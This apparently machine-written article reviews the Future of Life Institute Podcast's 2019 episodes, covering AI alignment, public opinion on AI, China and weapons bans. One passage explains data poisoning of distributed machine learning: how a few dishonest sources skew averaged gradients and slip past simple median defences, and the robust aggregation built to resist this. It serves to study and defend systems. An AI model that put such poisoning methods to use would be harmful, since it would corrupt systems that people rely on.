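# The Future of Life Institute Podcast in 2019, Ariel Conn's Last Year as Host

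## What did the podcast publish in 2019, and who made it?

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is an interview show about the largest risks from technology. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, produces it. On Apple's podcast directory, FLI says it works on artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change through grantmaking, educational outreach, and advocacy at the United Nations, in the US government and in European Union institutions. In 2019 Ariel Conn hosted most of the episodes FLI released, and Lucas Perry hosted the rest. Conn handed the main show to Perry that autumn.

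Many of the interviews concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The AI episodes also refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most mental tasks, and to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value.

FLI was also an advocate on these subjects. In a fundraising appeal, Kumar (2019), in *FLI November, 2019 Newsletter*, listed the podcasts among the work the year's donations had supported, along with advising on AI bills in California and Congress and speaking at UN talks on behalf of scientists who oppose lethal autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack human targets without a person deciding each attack. Conn recorded one of the year's episodes, "Why Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons", at those talks.

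### Conn's show and its format

Conn took over as host in July 2016. Kumar (2018) told subscribers in *FLI June, 2018 Newsletter* to expect a new episode on the last business day of each month, on any of FLI's "major concern areas". The episodes from August to November 2018 fit that description. The Future of Life Institute's online archive, *Our content*, lists interviews from those months on AI governance, AI and nuclear weapons, climate change, and biotechnology, plus one with the astronomer Martin Rees that covered most of these topics as well as overpopulation and cryogenics.

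Conn usually talked to two experts per episode. Her eleven monthly episodes in 2019 averaged 49 minutes, according to the running times on FLI's feed. The shortest, at 32 minutes, was with the political scientist Baobao Zhang, and the longest, at 69 minutes, was with Simon Beard and Haydn Belfield, who study existential risk at Cambridge. FLI also put transcripts on its website, so it is still easy to check what a guest said.

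Every January, the podcast reviewed the previous year's AI research, according to FLI's notes to the 2019 edition. Every December, it discussed reasons for hope. Perry kept the episode on hope when he took over the show, but the January review did not return in 2020.

Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018), which came out on 21 December 2018, is a useful example of Conn at work, partly because she broke her own routine and said so. She told listeners she was dropping the "standard two-guest interview format" because the topic needed more people. Over a few days she interviewed six:

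- Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, physicists and co-founders of FLI
- Gaia Dempsey, a technology entrepreneur
- Allison Duettmann, a researcher at the Foresight Institute
- Josh Clark, co-host of the podcast *Stuff You Should Know*
- Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute

She then merged the recordings into a programme of just over two hours.

Her first big question was whether technology can solve today's problems. Aguirre thought it could help with any of them, because he sees technology as extending people's ability to get what they want. His examples were problems where persuasion has mostly failed. He argued that people are unlikely to give up meat quickly on ethical grounds, but that very few would keep eating it if a substitute were as tasty, healthier and cheaper. He also argued that societies are bad at planning over decades, but that a cheap, energy-dense,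 fast-charging battery would still make global warming much easier to deal with.

Tegmark, by contrast, said that the technology to end poverty already exists and that people starve because of how societies steer it. He described FLI's core goal as bringing attention back to that steering and its destination. It is hard to accept both examples fully, because if the means to end poverty can go unused for lack of political will, a better battery might too. Aguirre did grant that the climate problem is ultimately social and political.

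Conn told Dempsey that she doubted technology would be enough by itself and worried about companies building it for profit while too few people understood it. Dempsey answered that much of the remedy has little to do with technology, and that schools should teach children from a young age to examine the motives of whoever creates and distributes the information they receive.

### Three series on one feed

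Perry, who also worked at FLI, started a second series, the AI Alignment Podcast, in April 2018. His guests came from machine learning, governance, ethics, philosophy and psychology, and in the first year they included the philosophers Peter Singer and William MacAskill. Kumar promised a new episode on the 15th of each month or the Monday after. Conn kept fairly close to her own timetable in 2019, though she released no episode in March and published July's on 1 August. Perry's schedule slipped more, with two interviews in January, two in April and none in June.

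The third series, *Not Cool*, was also Conn's. Kumar (2019), in *FLI September, 2019 Newsletter*, announced it as a run of short climate interviews that would appear every Tuesday and Thursday. All three series were on one channel, which listeners could find by searching for "Future of Life Institute" in any podcast app.

This makes it easy to credit Conn with Perry's interviews. Perry's episodes normally carried the prefix "AIAP" on the feed, which means little to anyone who does not know the series. One of them, a conversation with the computer scientist El Mahdi El Mhamdi, had no prefix. Conn's monthly episodes had none either until the end of May, so anyone going by titles alone could easily have mistaken the El Mhamdi episode for one of hers.

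Perry and Conn also covered some of the same subjects. In August 2019 Perry released an interview about AI in China with Jeffrey Ding, and two weeks later Conn released one on the same topic with Helen Toner and Elsa Kania. Ding worked at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford. In Future of Life Institute's *On the Governance of AI with Jade Leung* (2019), Perry's guest was Leung, who also worked there. Conn had talked to Zhang, an affiliate of the same centre.

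Conn hosted the FLI Podcast up to September and Perry from October, so the label alone does not identify the host. FLI's current podcast page lists the alignment and climate series as "sequences" within a single show, which makes the series harder to tell apart. Checking both the series and the date is a safe way to identify an episode's host.

### The year's episodes

The podcast feed had 56 entries in 2019. In the table, "monthly" means the main FLI Podcast and "alignment" means Perry's series. Most dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *Our content*, and a few come from the feed, where entries sometimes appeared a day or more later than on the website.

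| Date | Guests | Host and series | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Jan | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Perry, alignment | AI that learns a person's goals by cooperating with them |
| 25 Jan | Baobao Zhang | Conn, monthly | American public opinion on AI |
| 30 Jan | El Mahdi El Mhamdi | Perry, alignment | Machine learning spread over unreliable computers |
| 31 Jan | David Krueger, Roman Yampolskiy | Conn, monthly | AI progress in 2018 |
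| 21 Feb | Joshua Greene | Perry, alignment | Human cognition |
| 28 Feb (two parts) | Matthew Meselson, with Max Tegmark | Conn, monthly | Biological weapons |
| 6 Mar | Geoffrey Irving | Perry, alignment | Training AI through debate |
| 3 Apr | A physician, a lawyer and two human rights specialists | Conn, monthly | The case against lethal autonomous weapons |
| 11 and 25 Apr | Rohin Shah | Perry, alignment | Overview of technical alignment research |
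| 30 Apr | Fran Moore, Nick Obradovich | Conn, monthly | Social and economic effects of climate change |
| 23 May | Mike Johnson, Andrés Gómez Emilsson | Perry, alignment | Consciousness |
| 31 May | Ashley Llorens, Francesca Rossi | Conn, monthly | AI safety and ethics in practice |
| 28 June | Jeffrey Lewis, Alex Bell | Conn, monthly | Nuclear weapons testing |
| 22 July | Jade Leung | Perry, alignment | AI governance |
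| 1 Aug | Simon Beard, Haydn Belfield | Conn, monthly | Climate change as an existential threat |
| 16 Aug | Jeffrey Ding | Perry, alignment | China's AI strategy |
| 30 Aug | Helen Toner, Elsa Kania | Conn, monthly | AI in China and the arms race story |
| 3 Sept to 27 Nov (28 entries) | 31 climate experts | Conn, *Not Cool* | Climate science, policy and adaptation |
| 17 Sept | Stuart Armstrong | Perry, alignment | Working out a person's preferences |
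| 30 Sept | Dave Denkenberger, Joshua Pearce | Conn, monthly | Feeding people after a global catastrophe |
| 8 Oct | Stuart Russell | Perry, alignment | His book *Human Compatible* |
| 31 Oct | Anthony Aguirre | Perry, monthly | Physics and the nature of reality |
| 15 Nov | Wendell Wallach | Perry, alignment | Machine ethics and AI governance |
| 2 Dec | Stefan Schubert | Perry, monthly | Psychology of existential risk |
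| 16 Dec | Jan Leike | Perry, alignment | Safety research at DeepMind |
| 28 Dec | The FLI team | Perry, monthly | Hope for 2020 |
| 31 Dec | Yuval Noah Harari, Max Tegmark | Perry, monthly | Consciousness, morality and myth |

Conn hosted 39 of the 56 entries, but 28 of those were climate interviews for *Not Cool*, all from a single autumn. Her other 11 were monthly podcast entries (counting the Meselson interview as two), with four on AI, four on weapons, two on climate change and one on food after a catastrophe. The remaining 17 were 13 episodes of the AI Alignment Podcast and four monthly episodes from Perry.

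A count from FLI's archive will be slightly low, because the list under Conn's name omits "Why Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons" and the list for the AI Alignment Podcast omits the Leung episode. FLI gives a total of 27 for *Not Cool*, one fewer than the feed, which has a three-minute prologue, 26 numbered interviews and a four-minute epilogue. FLI presumably left out either the prologue or the epilogue.

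The releases were unevenly spread. FLI put out 19 entries across two series from January to August, and 33 from September to November. The twelve October entries were ten *Not Cool* episodes, Perry's interview with Russell, and, on the 31st, the first monthly episode hosted by Perry. Conn's final monthly episode had been Future of Life Institute's *Feeding Everyone in a Global Catastrophe with Dave Denkenberger & Joshua Pearce* (2019), on 30 September. Kumar (2019) thanked Conn and announced the change of host in *FLI October, 2019 Newsletter*. For most of October, listeners still heard Conn twice a week on *Not Cool*, although she no longer hosted the main monthly show.

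Not counting *Not Cool*, six of the other 28 entries feature an FLI co-founder, board member or staff. Tegmark joined both halves of the Meselson interview and the conversation with Harari. Rossi, who sat on FLI's board, Aguirre and the FLI team had an episode each. Conn and Perry each hosted three of the six. Four came out during Conn's months, counting the October interview with Aguirre that Perry hosted, and two came out in the last week of December.

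### What listeners chose

*FLI December, 2019 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2020) listed two "most popular" episodes of the year for each series. For the monthly podcast, they were the episodes with Moore and Obradovich on the side effects of climate change and with Llorens and Rossi on applying AI safety and ethics today. For the AI Alignment Podcast, they were the episode with Johnson and Gómez Emilsson on consciousness, and the first part of Shah's overview of alignment research. For *Not Cool*, they were the episodes with Tim Lenton on climate tipping points and with John Cook on misinformation.

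Kumar gave no download figures and did not explain how FLI had measured popularity. If the ranking used total plays, older episodes had an advantage. The Harari interview had been out for only ten days on 10 January 2020, the date of the newsletter. The four favourites from the two longer-running series all date from April and May, and the two from *Not Cool* were its first and third episodes, both released in its opening week. But age cannot fully explain the list, because it includes none of the January or February interviews.

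The only other sign of the audience's size is in the fundraising appeal, where Kumar wrote that FLI's three podcasts "regularly rank among the top 100 in the technology category on Apple Podcasts". Kumar did not say how many people listened, but the same list includes about 20,000 views for a video on lethal autonomous weapons and an average of 72,000 visitors a month to the website.

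## What did the AI episodes say, from the Puerto Rico conference to China?

FLI opened 2019 with Beneficial AGI 2019, a meeting in Puerto Rico about how to make AGI safe and what to use it for. The programme, which Gronlund (2019) published in *Beneficial AGI 2019*, began with a technical and strategy workshop on 3 and 4 January, followed by a conference that ended on the 7th. FLI had surveyed the participants and built a set of panels around the questions that divided them most, including whether to build superintelligence at all, what should happen to humans, who or what should be in control, and whether AGI should be conscious.

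Conn was one of the conference's nine organisers, but Perry recorded the podcast's three interviews there. Many of the year's guests were on the conference programme, including Krueger, Rossi and Toner, whom Conn interviewed later in the year, and Shah, Leung, Russell, Wallach and Leike, who appeared on Perry's series. The AI episodes therefore drew heavily on people FLI already knew.

### Three interviews from Puerto Rico

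Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave a workshop talk on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. FLI posted no video or slides of it, so the best record from the event is Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number that goes up when the system does well, and the system learns to maximise it. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour to infer the reward they seem to be pursuing. In the cooperative version, the person and the machine work together towards the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is.

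Hadfield-Menell calls the goal θ (theta). At each step the world is in some state *s*, the human takes an action *a*ᴴ, the robot takes an action *a*ᴿ, and both receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ). The robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ, so it does best by learning about the human as it goes. Suppose its owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee, the right drink gives a reward of 10, the wrong one gives 0, and asking reduces the reward by 1. Guessing gives an expected reward of 5, and asking gives 9. A robot with the fixed goal of making tea would have no reason to ask.

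He justified this set-up by arguing that AI researchers had borrowed the wrong ideal from economics, an individual who is good at pursuing its own goals. He wanted to judge the person and the machine as one unit. In practice, he said, a designer writes an objective, watches what the system does, and then changes the objective, but the theory leaves the designer out. He also argued that a mistake about the objective is much more serious than a mistake about physics, because a system that learns can correct its physics by observing the world, but by default, nothing it observes will show that its objective is wrong.

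Perry objected that people's preferences change. Hadfield-Menell agreed, and said the model was "not an accurate model of the world" but a related problem on which researchers could make progress. That seems a reasonable defence of a first step. But the model includes only one human, so it does not address disagreement between people, the subject of the panels. The idea lasted under another name. When Hadfield-Menell appeared on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, in 2021, the host introduced the work as "assistance games".

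In the Future of Life Institute's *The Byzantine Generals' Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019), El Mahdi El Mhamdi discussed what happens when some of the people or machines teaching a system are dishonest. He started from a classic computer science puzzle in which three generals surround a city and decide by majority vote whether to attack or retreat. General A wants to attack, General B wants to retreat, and General C is secretly working for the city. C tells A "attack" and B "retreat", so A counts two votes to attack, B counts two votes to retreat, and A attacks alone.

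Comparing messages does not help. B tells A that C voted to retreat, which contradicts what C told A, but A cannot tell whether C gave two different answers or B is misreporting C's vote. The same thing happens in larger groups. With 34 traitors among 100 generals, the 66 loyal ones may split evenly, and then each loyal camp of 33 faces 67 others, 34 of them traitors. If the generals cannot sign their messages, they cannot guarantee agreement once a third or more of them may be corrupt.

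This matters for AI because many systems learn from many sources at once. Each source produces a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change to make to each part of the model. The usual method is to average the gradients, which lets a single attacker control the result. If 99 users each push a number up by 1 and one attacker pushes it down by 200, the average moves down by about 1. El Mhamdi's example was a video site where a few hyperactive accounts teach the recommendation system that anti-vaccine propaganda is a good answer to a parent's search for medical advice. Corrupting a system through the examples it learns from is called data poisoning.

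Perry asked why 20 bad accounts should matter against 10,000 good ones. El Mhamdi answered that an account can increase its influence by commenting early, attracting replies and posting follow-up videos. He admitted he did not know how any real platform weighs such behaviour, so this part of the argument is a plausible scenario, not a finding.

Using the median works in the example above, where it stays at 1, but it is not enough for a modern model, which has millions of numbers to adjust. Honest sources disagree slightly about all of them, and El Mhamdi and his colleagues showed that an attacker can add up those small disagreements and shift one number by the total, while still looking like a typical source. Their defence combines two kinds of median and needs three-quarters of the sources to be reliable. He also described a method for sources that report at different times. It runs at (*N*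 − *F*)/*N* times the speed of ordinary training, where *N* is the number of sources and *F* the number of bad ones, so 20 bad accounts out of two billion would barely slow it.

All of this depends on honest sources outnumbering the rest. El Mhamdi said that on vaccines they might not, because people who think vaccines are safe rarely make videos about it. He wanted to give more weight to recognised experts, such as medical schools. That may work for vaccines, but someone would still have to choose the experts, which is harder on a subject like gun control, another of his examples. The technical problem remained in 2024, when *A Case for Byzantine Machine Learning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and Gupta) described poisoned data and faulty computers as obstacles to using machine learning in healthcare and self-driving cars.

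In *Human Cognition and the Nature of Intelligence with Joshua Greene*, Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, asked how brains combine concepts into thoughts. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same three concepts but mean different things, so the brain must somehow record who did what to whom.

In a study led by Steven Frankland, Greene's lab scanned people as they read sentences such as "the dog chased the cat". Activity in one small part of the temporal lobe showed, better than chance, which animal was doing the chasing, and activity in another part showed which was being chased. Word order does not explain this, because the result also held for "the cat was chased by the dog". Greene compared the two areas to variables in a computer program, slots that can hold any value. A brain with an "actor" slot and an "acted upon" slot can understand a giraffe chasing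 a Komodo dragon without ever having seen that happen. Doing better than chance is a modest result, though, and Greene pointed out that these scans are too slow to show a thought coming together.

He was less successful as a forecaster. He said that the algorithms of the day could not cope with a strange picture, such as one of a goat, a dog and Winston Churchill on roller skates in a rowing boat, and that AGI would have to start from perception and physical interaction, not from text. AI models now routinely describe such pictures, and developers built the most capable models largely on text, though he may still be right about how children learn.

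Greene's other work was closer to the conference's argument about goals. He had sat on the panel about what civilisation should strive for, which Perry moderated. His lab had been testing the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that a fair choice is one you would make without knowing who you would be. The researchers described a self-driving car that can either hit nine people or swerve and kill its passenger. Some participants first imagined being one of the ten, without knowing which. Almost all of them wanted the car to swerve, and they were then more likely than other participants to support a policy of saving the most lives. The effect also appeared in a medical dilemma and in donations of real money.

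Greene thought this could help people make better policy, but said that whether the change is an improvement depends partly on sharing his moral outlook. That caveat matters because anyone with an equal chance of being each of ten people will want to save nine of them, so a critic who thinks a car should give its passenger special protection can object that the exercise assumes its conclusion.

### What the public wanted

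While Perry was interviewing researchers about human goals, Conn interviewed Baobao Zhang, then a doctoral candidate in political science at Yale, about public opinion on AI in Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Zhang and her colleagues had surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They found that 82% thought AI should be carefully managed, a figure similar to earlier ones from the European Union. They also found that 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Women and people with low incomes or little education were among the least supportive.

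Zhang's team defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than today's median human at each task. The median respondent gave a 54% chance of this happening within ten years, by the middle of 2028. Of the respondents, 15% expected its effects to be extremely bad, possibly including human extinction, 5% expected them to be extremely good, and 18% did not know.

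AI researchers in a 2016 survey had expected such machines much later. Zhang warned that the two surveys were not directly comparable, because the researchers' definition was stricter. But when her team tried that definition in a pilot survey of the public, respondents still gave earlier dates. She suggested that people might have a different idea of what AI is, or might not know what AI research involves.

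Zhang was also surprised by how many respondents thought value alignment was important and likely to affect large numbers of people within a decade. They ranked it with the safety of self-driving cars and biased hiring software. When Conn asked whether respondents had known the term, Zhang said not necessarily, and that the survey had explained it as making AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". Respondents would have found it hard to call that unimportant, so the result is weak evidence that the public was worried about alignment as researchers understand it.

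The survey also included an experiment on a possible arms race with China, in which different respondents read different messages. Americans supported investing more in military AI to keep up with China, and also supported working hard with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race. Zhang said people did not seem to see the trade-off. Only a message about the risks of a race reduced support for military spending. Conn wondered whether respondents had misunderstood or just hoped the country could do both, and Zhang said she would need more research to answer. Conn's second explanation deserves more credit than it got, because wanting both is not obviously a mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while both were still building them.

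### A year of progress and the gaps in safety

Conn's yearly review came out six days after the Zhang interview. Her guests in Future of Life Institute's *AI Breakthroughs and Challenges in 2018 with David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy* (2019) were Krueger, a doctoral candidate in Montreal, and Yampolskiy, a professor at the University of Louisville. The show notes from Future of Life Institute list the advances they covered:

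- AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game *StarCraft II*, and AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins
- robot hands that could grasp and turn objects
- generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images by setting two neural networks against each other
- Google Duplex, a telephone assistant that sounded human

They also discussed deepfakes and Europe's new data protection law. Despite the episode's title, the two guests talked about why the word "breakthrough" can be misleading, and why there may have been more progress in 2018 than it seemed. Both could be true, since steady growth in scale can change a field a great deal without any single breakthrough. Several papers on the reading list are about scale, including one on training a well-known image model in 224 seconds and another on the growth of computing power in AI.

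As of late 2026, AlphaFold looks like the best choice, since it led to a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The most important item in the notes may be a paper on the reading list. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the design behind today's language models.

In May, Conn asked her guests what they hoped AI would do before asking what could go wrong. They were Ashley Llorens, who ran the Intelligent Systems Center at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics. In the Future of Life Institute's *Applying AI Safety & Ethics Today with Ashley Llorens & Francesca Rossi* (2019), Rossi argued that advanced AI is only a means, and that developers should first decide what future they want. She chose the UN's 17 sustainable development goals. She was speaking from a UN summit in Geneva on using AI to meet those goals. Attendance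 at the summit had grown from about 400 people to 3,200 in three years.

The UN goals have the advantage that governments have already agreed to them, but they are very broad, and Llorens's hopes show how much they leave undecided. He wanted robots that could work under the sea, on distant space missions and in places too dangerous for people. His main example was a team of robots searching a building for hostile people. This would make police officers safer because they could stay outside, but whether it is part of the future people want depends on how well the robots can tell who is hostile.

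Llorens said that computer vision in 2019 could recognise objects from a fixed list very accurately, but a real building contains things that are not on the list. A robot would have to determine from partial glimpses whether a person was friendly, and then predict the results of its actions in a world much messier than a game. He thought people discussing machine ethics usually considered what a machine should do in a given situation and overlooked that it might not be able to identify the situation.

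Rossi wanted more realistic simulations for testing, and a better understanding of the pattern of a system's errors as well as their number. The pattern matters because two systems that are each wrong 2% of the time are not equally safe if one makes all its mistakes about the same group of people. She also said that fairness has many definitions, and that developers should choose one at the start, together with the people the product will affect. If they check for fairness only when the product is finished, they may have to start again. The last gap she named was explanation, since people will not keep trusting a system that cannot show why it recommends something.

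### Toner and Kania on China

The August episode, *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, questioned the idea of an AI arms race, which was already shaping American policy. Conn talked to Helen Toner and Elsa Kania of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner had spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI, and Kania specialised in the Chinese military.

Kania's main objection to the term "arms race" was that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and its economic and social effects might matter more than its military ones in the near term. When people asked her who was winning, she asked what they meant by "who" and by "winning". American and Chinese companies and researchers depended on each other, and leading in basic research is different from leading in commercial use.

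Both guests thought Americans had misread China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kania, who had helped translate it, said that Chinese science plans often use such language and that the government seemed to have written this one for a domestic audience. She said the plan also openly admits that China was well behind the United States in some respects. It was partly a response to an American plan from 2016. Toner found it "a little bit farcical" that Americans then became alarmed that China had an AI strategy and they did not.

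Toner also took apart the claim that China's huge population and weak privacy rules give it a decisive advantage in data:

- Companies struggle to use what they collect, and reports suggested that data inside the Chinese company Tencent was badly divided up.
- American companies have users all over the world, so they often have as many as Chinese ones or more.
- Data helps only with related problems. Records of online shopping in China will not teach a system to analyse aerial photographs.
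- Some systems make their own data. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and became better than an earlier version that had learned from human games.

Both thought talent would matter more, and Kania worried that US immigration policy was putting an American advantage at risk.

No guest on the episode argued the other side, so listeners heard it second-hand. Conn brought up an op-ed in which the investor Peter Thiel claimed that Chinese technology development is naturally part of the military. Toner said people in Washington often made a similar complaint, that Google had pulled out of a Pentagon project while doing research in China that would go straight to the Chinese army. She replied that Google still worked with the US military in other ways, and that Amazon and Microsoft were competing for a large Pentagon contract. Kania said that China's policy of "military-civil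 fusion", which aims to link commercial and defence research, was still largely an aspiration and in part an imitation of the United States.

These are good answers to the claim that all Chinese research immediately becomes military technology, but weaker answers to the more careful claim that the Chinese government could demand a company's help whenever it wanted. Kania more or less accepted the second claim. She doubted that a Chinese company would refuse the government outright, or that its employees would be free to protest as Google's had. Both guests condemned the use of facial recognition against Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and Kania wanted "red lines" on research with Chinese military institutions. They objected to the phrase "arms race" because they thought it directed attention to the wrong dangers.

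Other analysts have since made similar arguments. Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI makes up only about 1% of the US defence budget, and that the real competition is over which military can adopt it successfully.

Neither Toner nor Kania mentioned computer chips, now one of the main American tools for holding back Chinese AI. Toner's last point about data could have led there, because access to chips becomes more important if a developer can replace data with computation. In a November 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, she said there was still very little agreement on what chip export controls were for, partly because hurting China was one of the few aims that people in Washington shared. But she did not oppose controls in general. In a conversation published by 80,000 Hours, she dismissed the industry's argument that China would sell chips to the United Arab Emirates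 if American companies did not, saying that China could not make them.

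## What did the show say about biological, autonomous and nuclear weapons?

In Conn's four monthly episodes on weapons, her guests discussed the existing ban on biological weapons, the ban campaigners want on lethal autonomous weapons, and the ban on nuclear tests. The test ban has never entered into force, but nearly every country observes it.

### Matthew Meselson and the cheap weapon

Matthew Meselson, a biologist at Harvard, began Future of Life Institute's *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019) with the experiment that made him known. James Watson and Francis Crick had proposed that DNA copies itself when its two strands separate and each gains a new partner. The biophysicist Max Delbrück thought a cell could not unwind such a long molecule, and suggested instead that DNA breaks and rejoins, which would leave old and new material mixed along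 both strands.

Meselson realised that density could settle the question. Bacteria that grow on heavy forms of ordinary atoms make heavy DNA. If they then switch to normal food, both theories predict that every molecule will be half heavy after one generation. After two generations, Watson and Crick's theory predicts that half the molecules will be half heavy and the rest light, while Delbrück's predicts that all of them will be about a quarter heavy. Meselson and Franklin Stahl separated the molecules in a centrifuge, and in 1958 they published a result that matched Watson and Crick's prediction. They wrote only that DNA has two "subunits", because the experiment did not prove that the subunits were single strands.

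In the early 1960s Meselson spent a summer at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. It assigned him to nuclear weapons, but he told his boss he knew nothing about them and asked to work on chemical and biological weapons instead. On a visit to Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre, he saw a seven-storey building with fake windows where the army made anthrax. When he asked why, his guide said that biological weapons were much cheaper than nuclear ones.

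Meselson thought the low cost of biological weapons was a reason to get rid of them. The United States could already afford nuclear weapons, so a cheap weapon of mass destruction would add little to its power, but it would give similar power to countries and groups that could not build a nuclear bomb. This argument relies only on self-interest, so it suited the officials he had to persuade. It is less convincing in a poor country with powerful enemies, where a cheap deterrent may look attractive. Meselson also hated to see his science misused, and he feared that secret attacks on people and crops could make it impossible to tell war from peace.

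Meselson planned his campaign like an experiment. Only the president could end the programme, so Meselson had to make the case to the president's advisers first, and to the public as well. An editor at the *Washington Post* gave him the names of about 30 science journalists. He also knew Richard Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, who had worked in the next building at Harvard. Meselson wrote papers for Kissinger, knowing that they would reach Nixon. He gave the arguments for and against every option because he thought a president making a decision would not find a lecture useful.

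Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, but that left the question of toxins, which are poisons such as botulinum that living things produce and that chemists might also be able to make. A position paper advised Nixon to keep the right to use toxins made in a laboratory. Meselson argued in his own paper that a weapon's origin should not decide whether it was acceptable. He borrowed a line from a newspaper editorial that asked how the president could renounce typhoid only to embrace botulism. Nixon then gave up all toxin weapons.

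### How much of it was Meselson's doing?

The host of Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, a later interview, says that Nixon ended toxin research "because of one man". Meselson has some evidence for this, which is second-hand but specific. He says Kissinger phoned Paul Doty, a Harvard colleague, on the night of the decision and told him that Meselson's paper had changed Nixon's mind.

He told Conn that nobody could have done any of it alone, and he singled out Julian Robinson, a British expert on chemical and biological weapons. He also said that the British government came up with the idea for the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, had asked for a review of the weapons in 1969, before Nixon gave them up.

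Meselson said the air force could not calculate how many planes an attack would need, the army worried about infecting its own soldiers, and the navy wanted clean ships. Nixon was giving up weapons his forces had never much wanted, which also makes the achievement look a little easier. It seems fair to credit Meselson with the toxin decision and to treat him as one important voice among several in the other decisions.

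FLI's *Dr. Matthew Meselson Wins 2019 Future of Life Award* (Gronlund, 2019) could easily mislead readers into thinking that the Biological Weapons Convention has a verification system, which it does not. Gronlund wrote that Meselson and his peers wanted an agreement with such a system, and that the convention came from their efforts. Meselson told Conn that the later Chemical Weapons Convention has compulsory inspections, while the biological treaty has only a kind of challenge procedure, which nobody had used and which would be hard to make work.

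He thought a verification system could work without finding everything, because a country that faces a heavy penalty for a single hidden weapon takes a large risk by keeping any. He added that even an unused inspection clause can help, because an official who wants to cheat has to persuade colleagues that no inspectors will come.

### Anthrax, herbicides and bees

The second part of the interview, Future of Life Institute's *Anthrax, Agent Orange, and Yellow Rain* (2019), illustrates what happens without inspections. In the spring of 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military biology laboratory. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Meselson joined a CIA working group, which judged that the victims had probably inhaled the bacteria. But according to textbooks, people fell ill within about a week of inhaling anthrax, and the deaths in Sverdlovsk had occurred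 over six weeks.

Meselson asked several times to visit, but Soviet officials found reasons to refuse, and he got in only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. His wife, the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin, went door to door with a list of the dead and asked their families where each person had lived and worked, and whether they had worked days or nights. On a map, the victims' homes were spread all over the south of the city, but their likely daytime locations were in a narrow strip running from the laboratory to the city's southern edge. According to weather records, the wind had blown steadily in that direction on only one day.

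Contaminated meat would not have caused cases along a straight line, so the anthrax must have come through the air. If everyone inhaled it on the same day, some victims took weeks to fall ill, which contradicted the textbooks. The team published its findings in *Science* in 1994, and Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* calls the paper an epidemiological classic.

The case is also awkward for FLI because Gronlund wrote that the convention "has prevented one of the most inhumane forms of warfare". The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, and seven years later a Soviet military laboratory released anthrax over a city. The treaty may have discouraged other countries, but it did not stop the Soviet weapons programme.

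Conn told listeners that Meselson's work had led to the prohibition of Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. Meselson said someone gave him an unreleased government study in which a main ingredient of Agent Orange caused birth defects in laboratory animals. He said he took it to Nixon's science adviser, who phoned an official at the Pentagon, and the two immediately cancelled Agent Orange.

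Meselson went to Vietnam only afterwards. American forces there were using other herbicides to destroy enemy crops. An officer assured him that no civilians lived in a valley they had sprayed, but Meselson's photographs showed hundreds of huts and enough rice fields to feed about five people per hut. The fields were no larger than in French photographs from the 1940s, though they would have expanded if an army had moved in. He sent his pictures to the American ambassador and General Creighton Abrams, who soon recommended stopping the programme, and Nixon stopped it. Meselson believed his pictures had helped, but said "I have no proof, only the time connection".

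Yellow Rain is the most disputed of the three cases. Around 1980, Hmong refugees from Laos described a yellow poison falling from aircraft. American officials suspected a fungal toxin, and a laboratory in Minnesota reported finding it. Meselson came to think that the yellow spots were bee droppings, because they contained pollen that had lost its protein, as pollen does when bees digest it. Sceptics said bees relieve themselves one at a time and could not cause a shower, so he and the bee biologist Thomas Seeley laid sheets of white paper in clearings in a Thai forest. Many spots appeared on the sheets all at once.

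He also said the Minnesota laboratory could have contaminated its own samples with the toxin, because it produced the same substance. The US Army tested at least 80 samples and the British at least 60, and neither found the toxin.

This is strong evidence about the spots but weaker evidence that no chemical attack took place. Some Hmong survivors still say that one did. Meselson said American investigators could not find a single refugee who told the same story twice, but he acknowledged that the interpreters might have been at fault. He said the US government had never accepted his explanation, though it had conceded that it might have been mistaken. Neither Conn nor Tegmark challenged him on these points, so listeners heard only his account.

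### The award and the "red line"

On 9 April 2019 Meselson received the $50,000 Future of Life Award at a conference in Boulder, Colorado. According to Gronlund, FLI gives the prize for a heroic act that greatly benefited humankind, done despite personal risk and without reward at the time. The first two awards went to the families of the Soviet officers Vasili Arkhipov, who prevented a nuclear attack on the United States in 1962, and Stanislav Petrov, who prevented a nuclear war over a false alarm in 1983. Meselson fits Gronlund's description less well, because he spent years persuading officials from a secure post at Harvard and did not mention any personal risk in his work against biological weapons.

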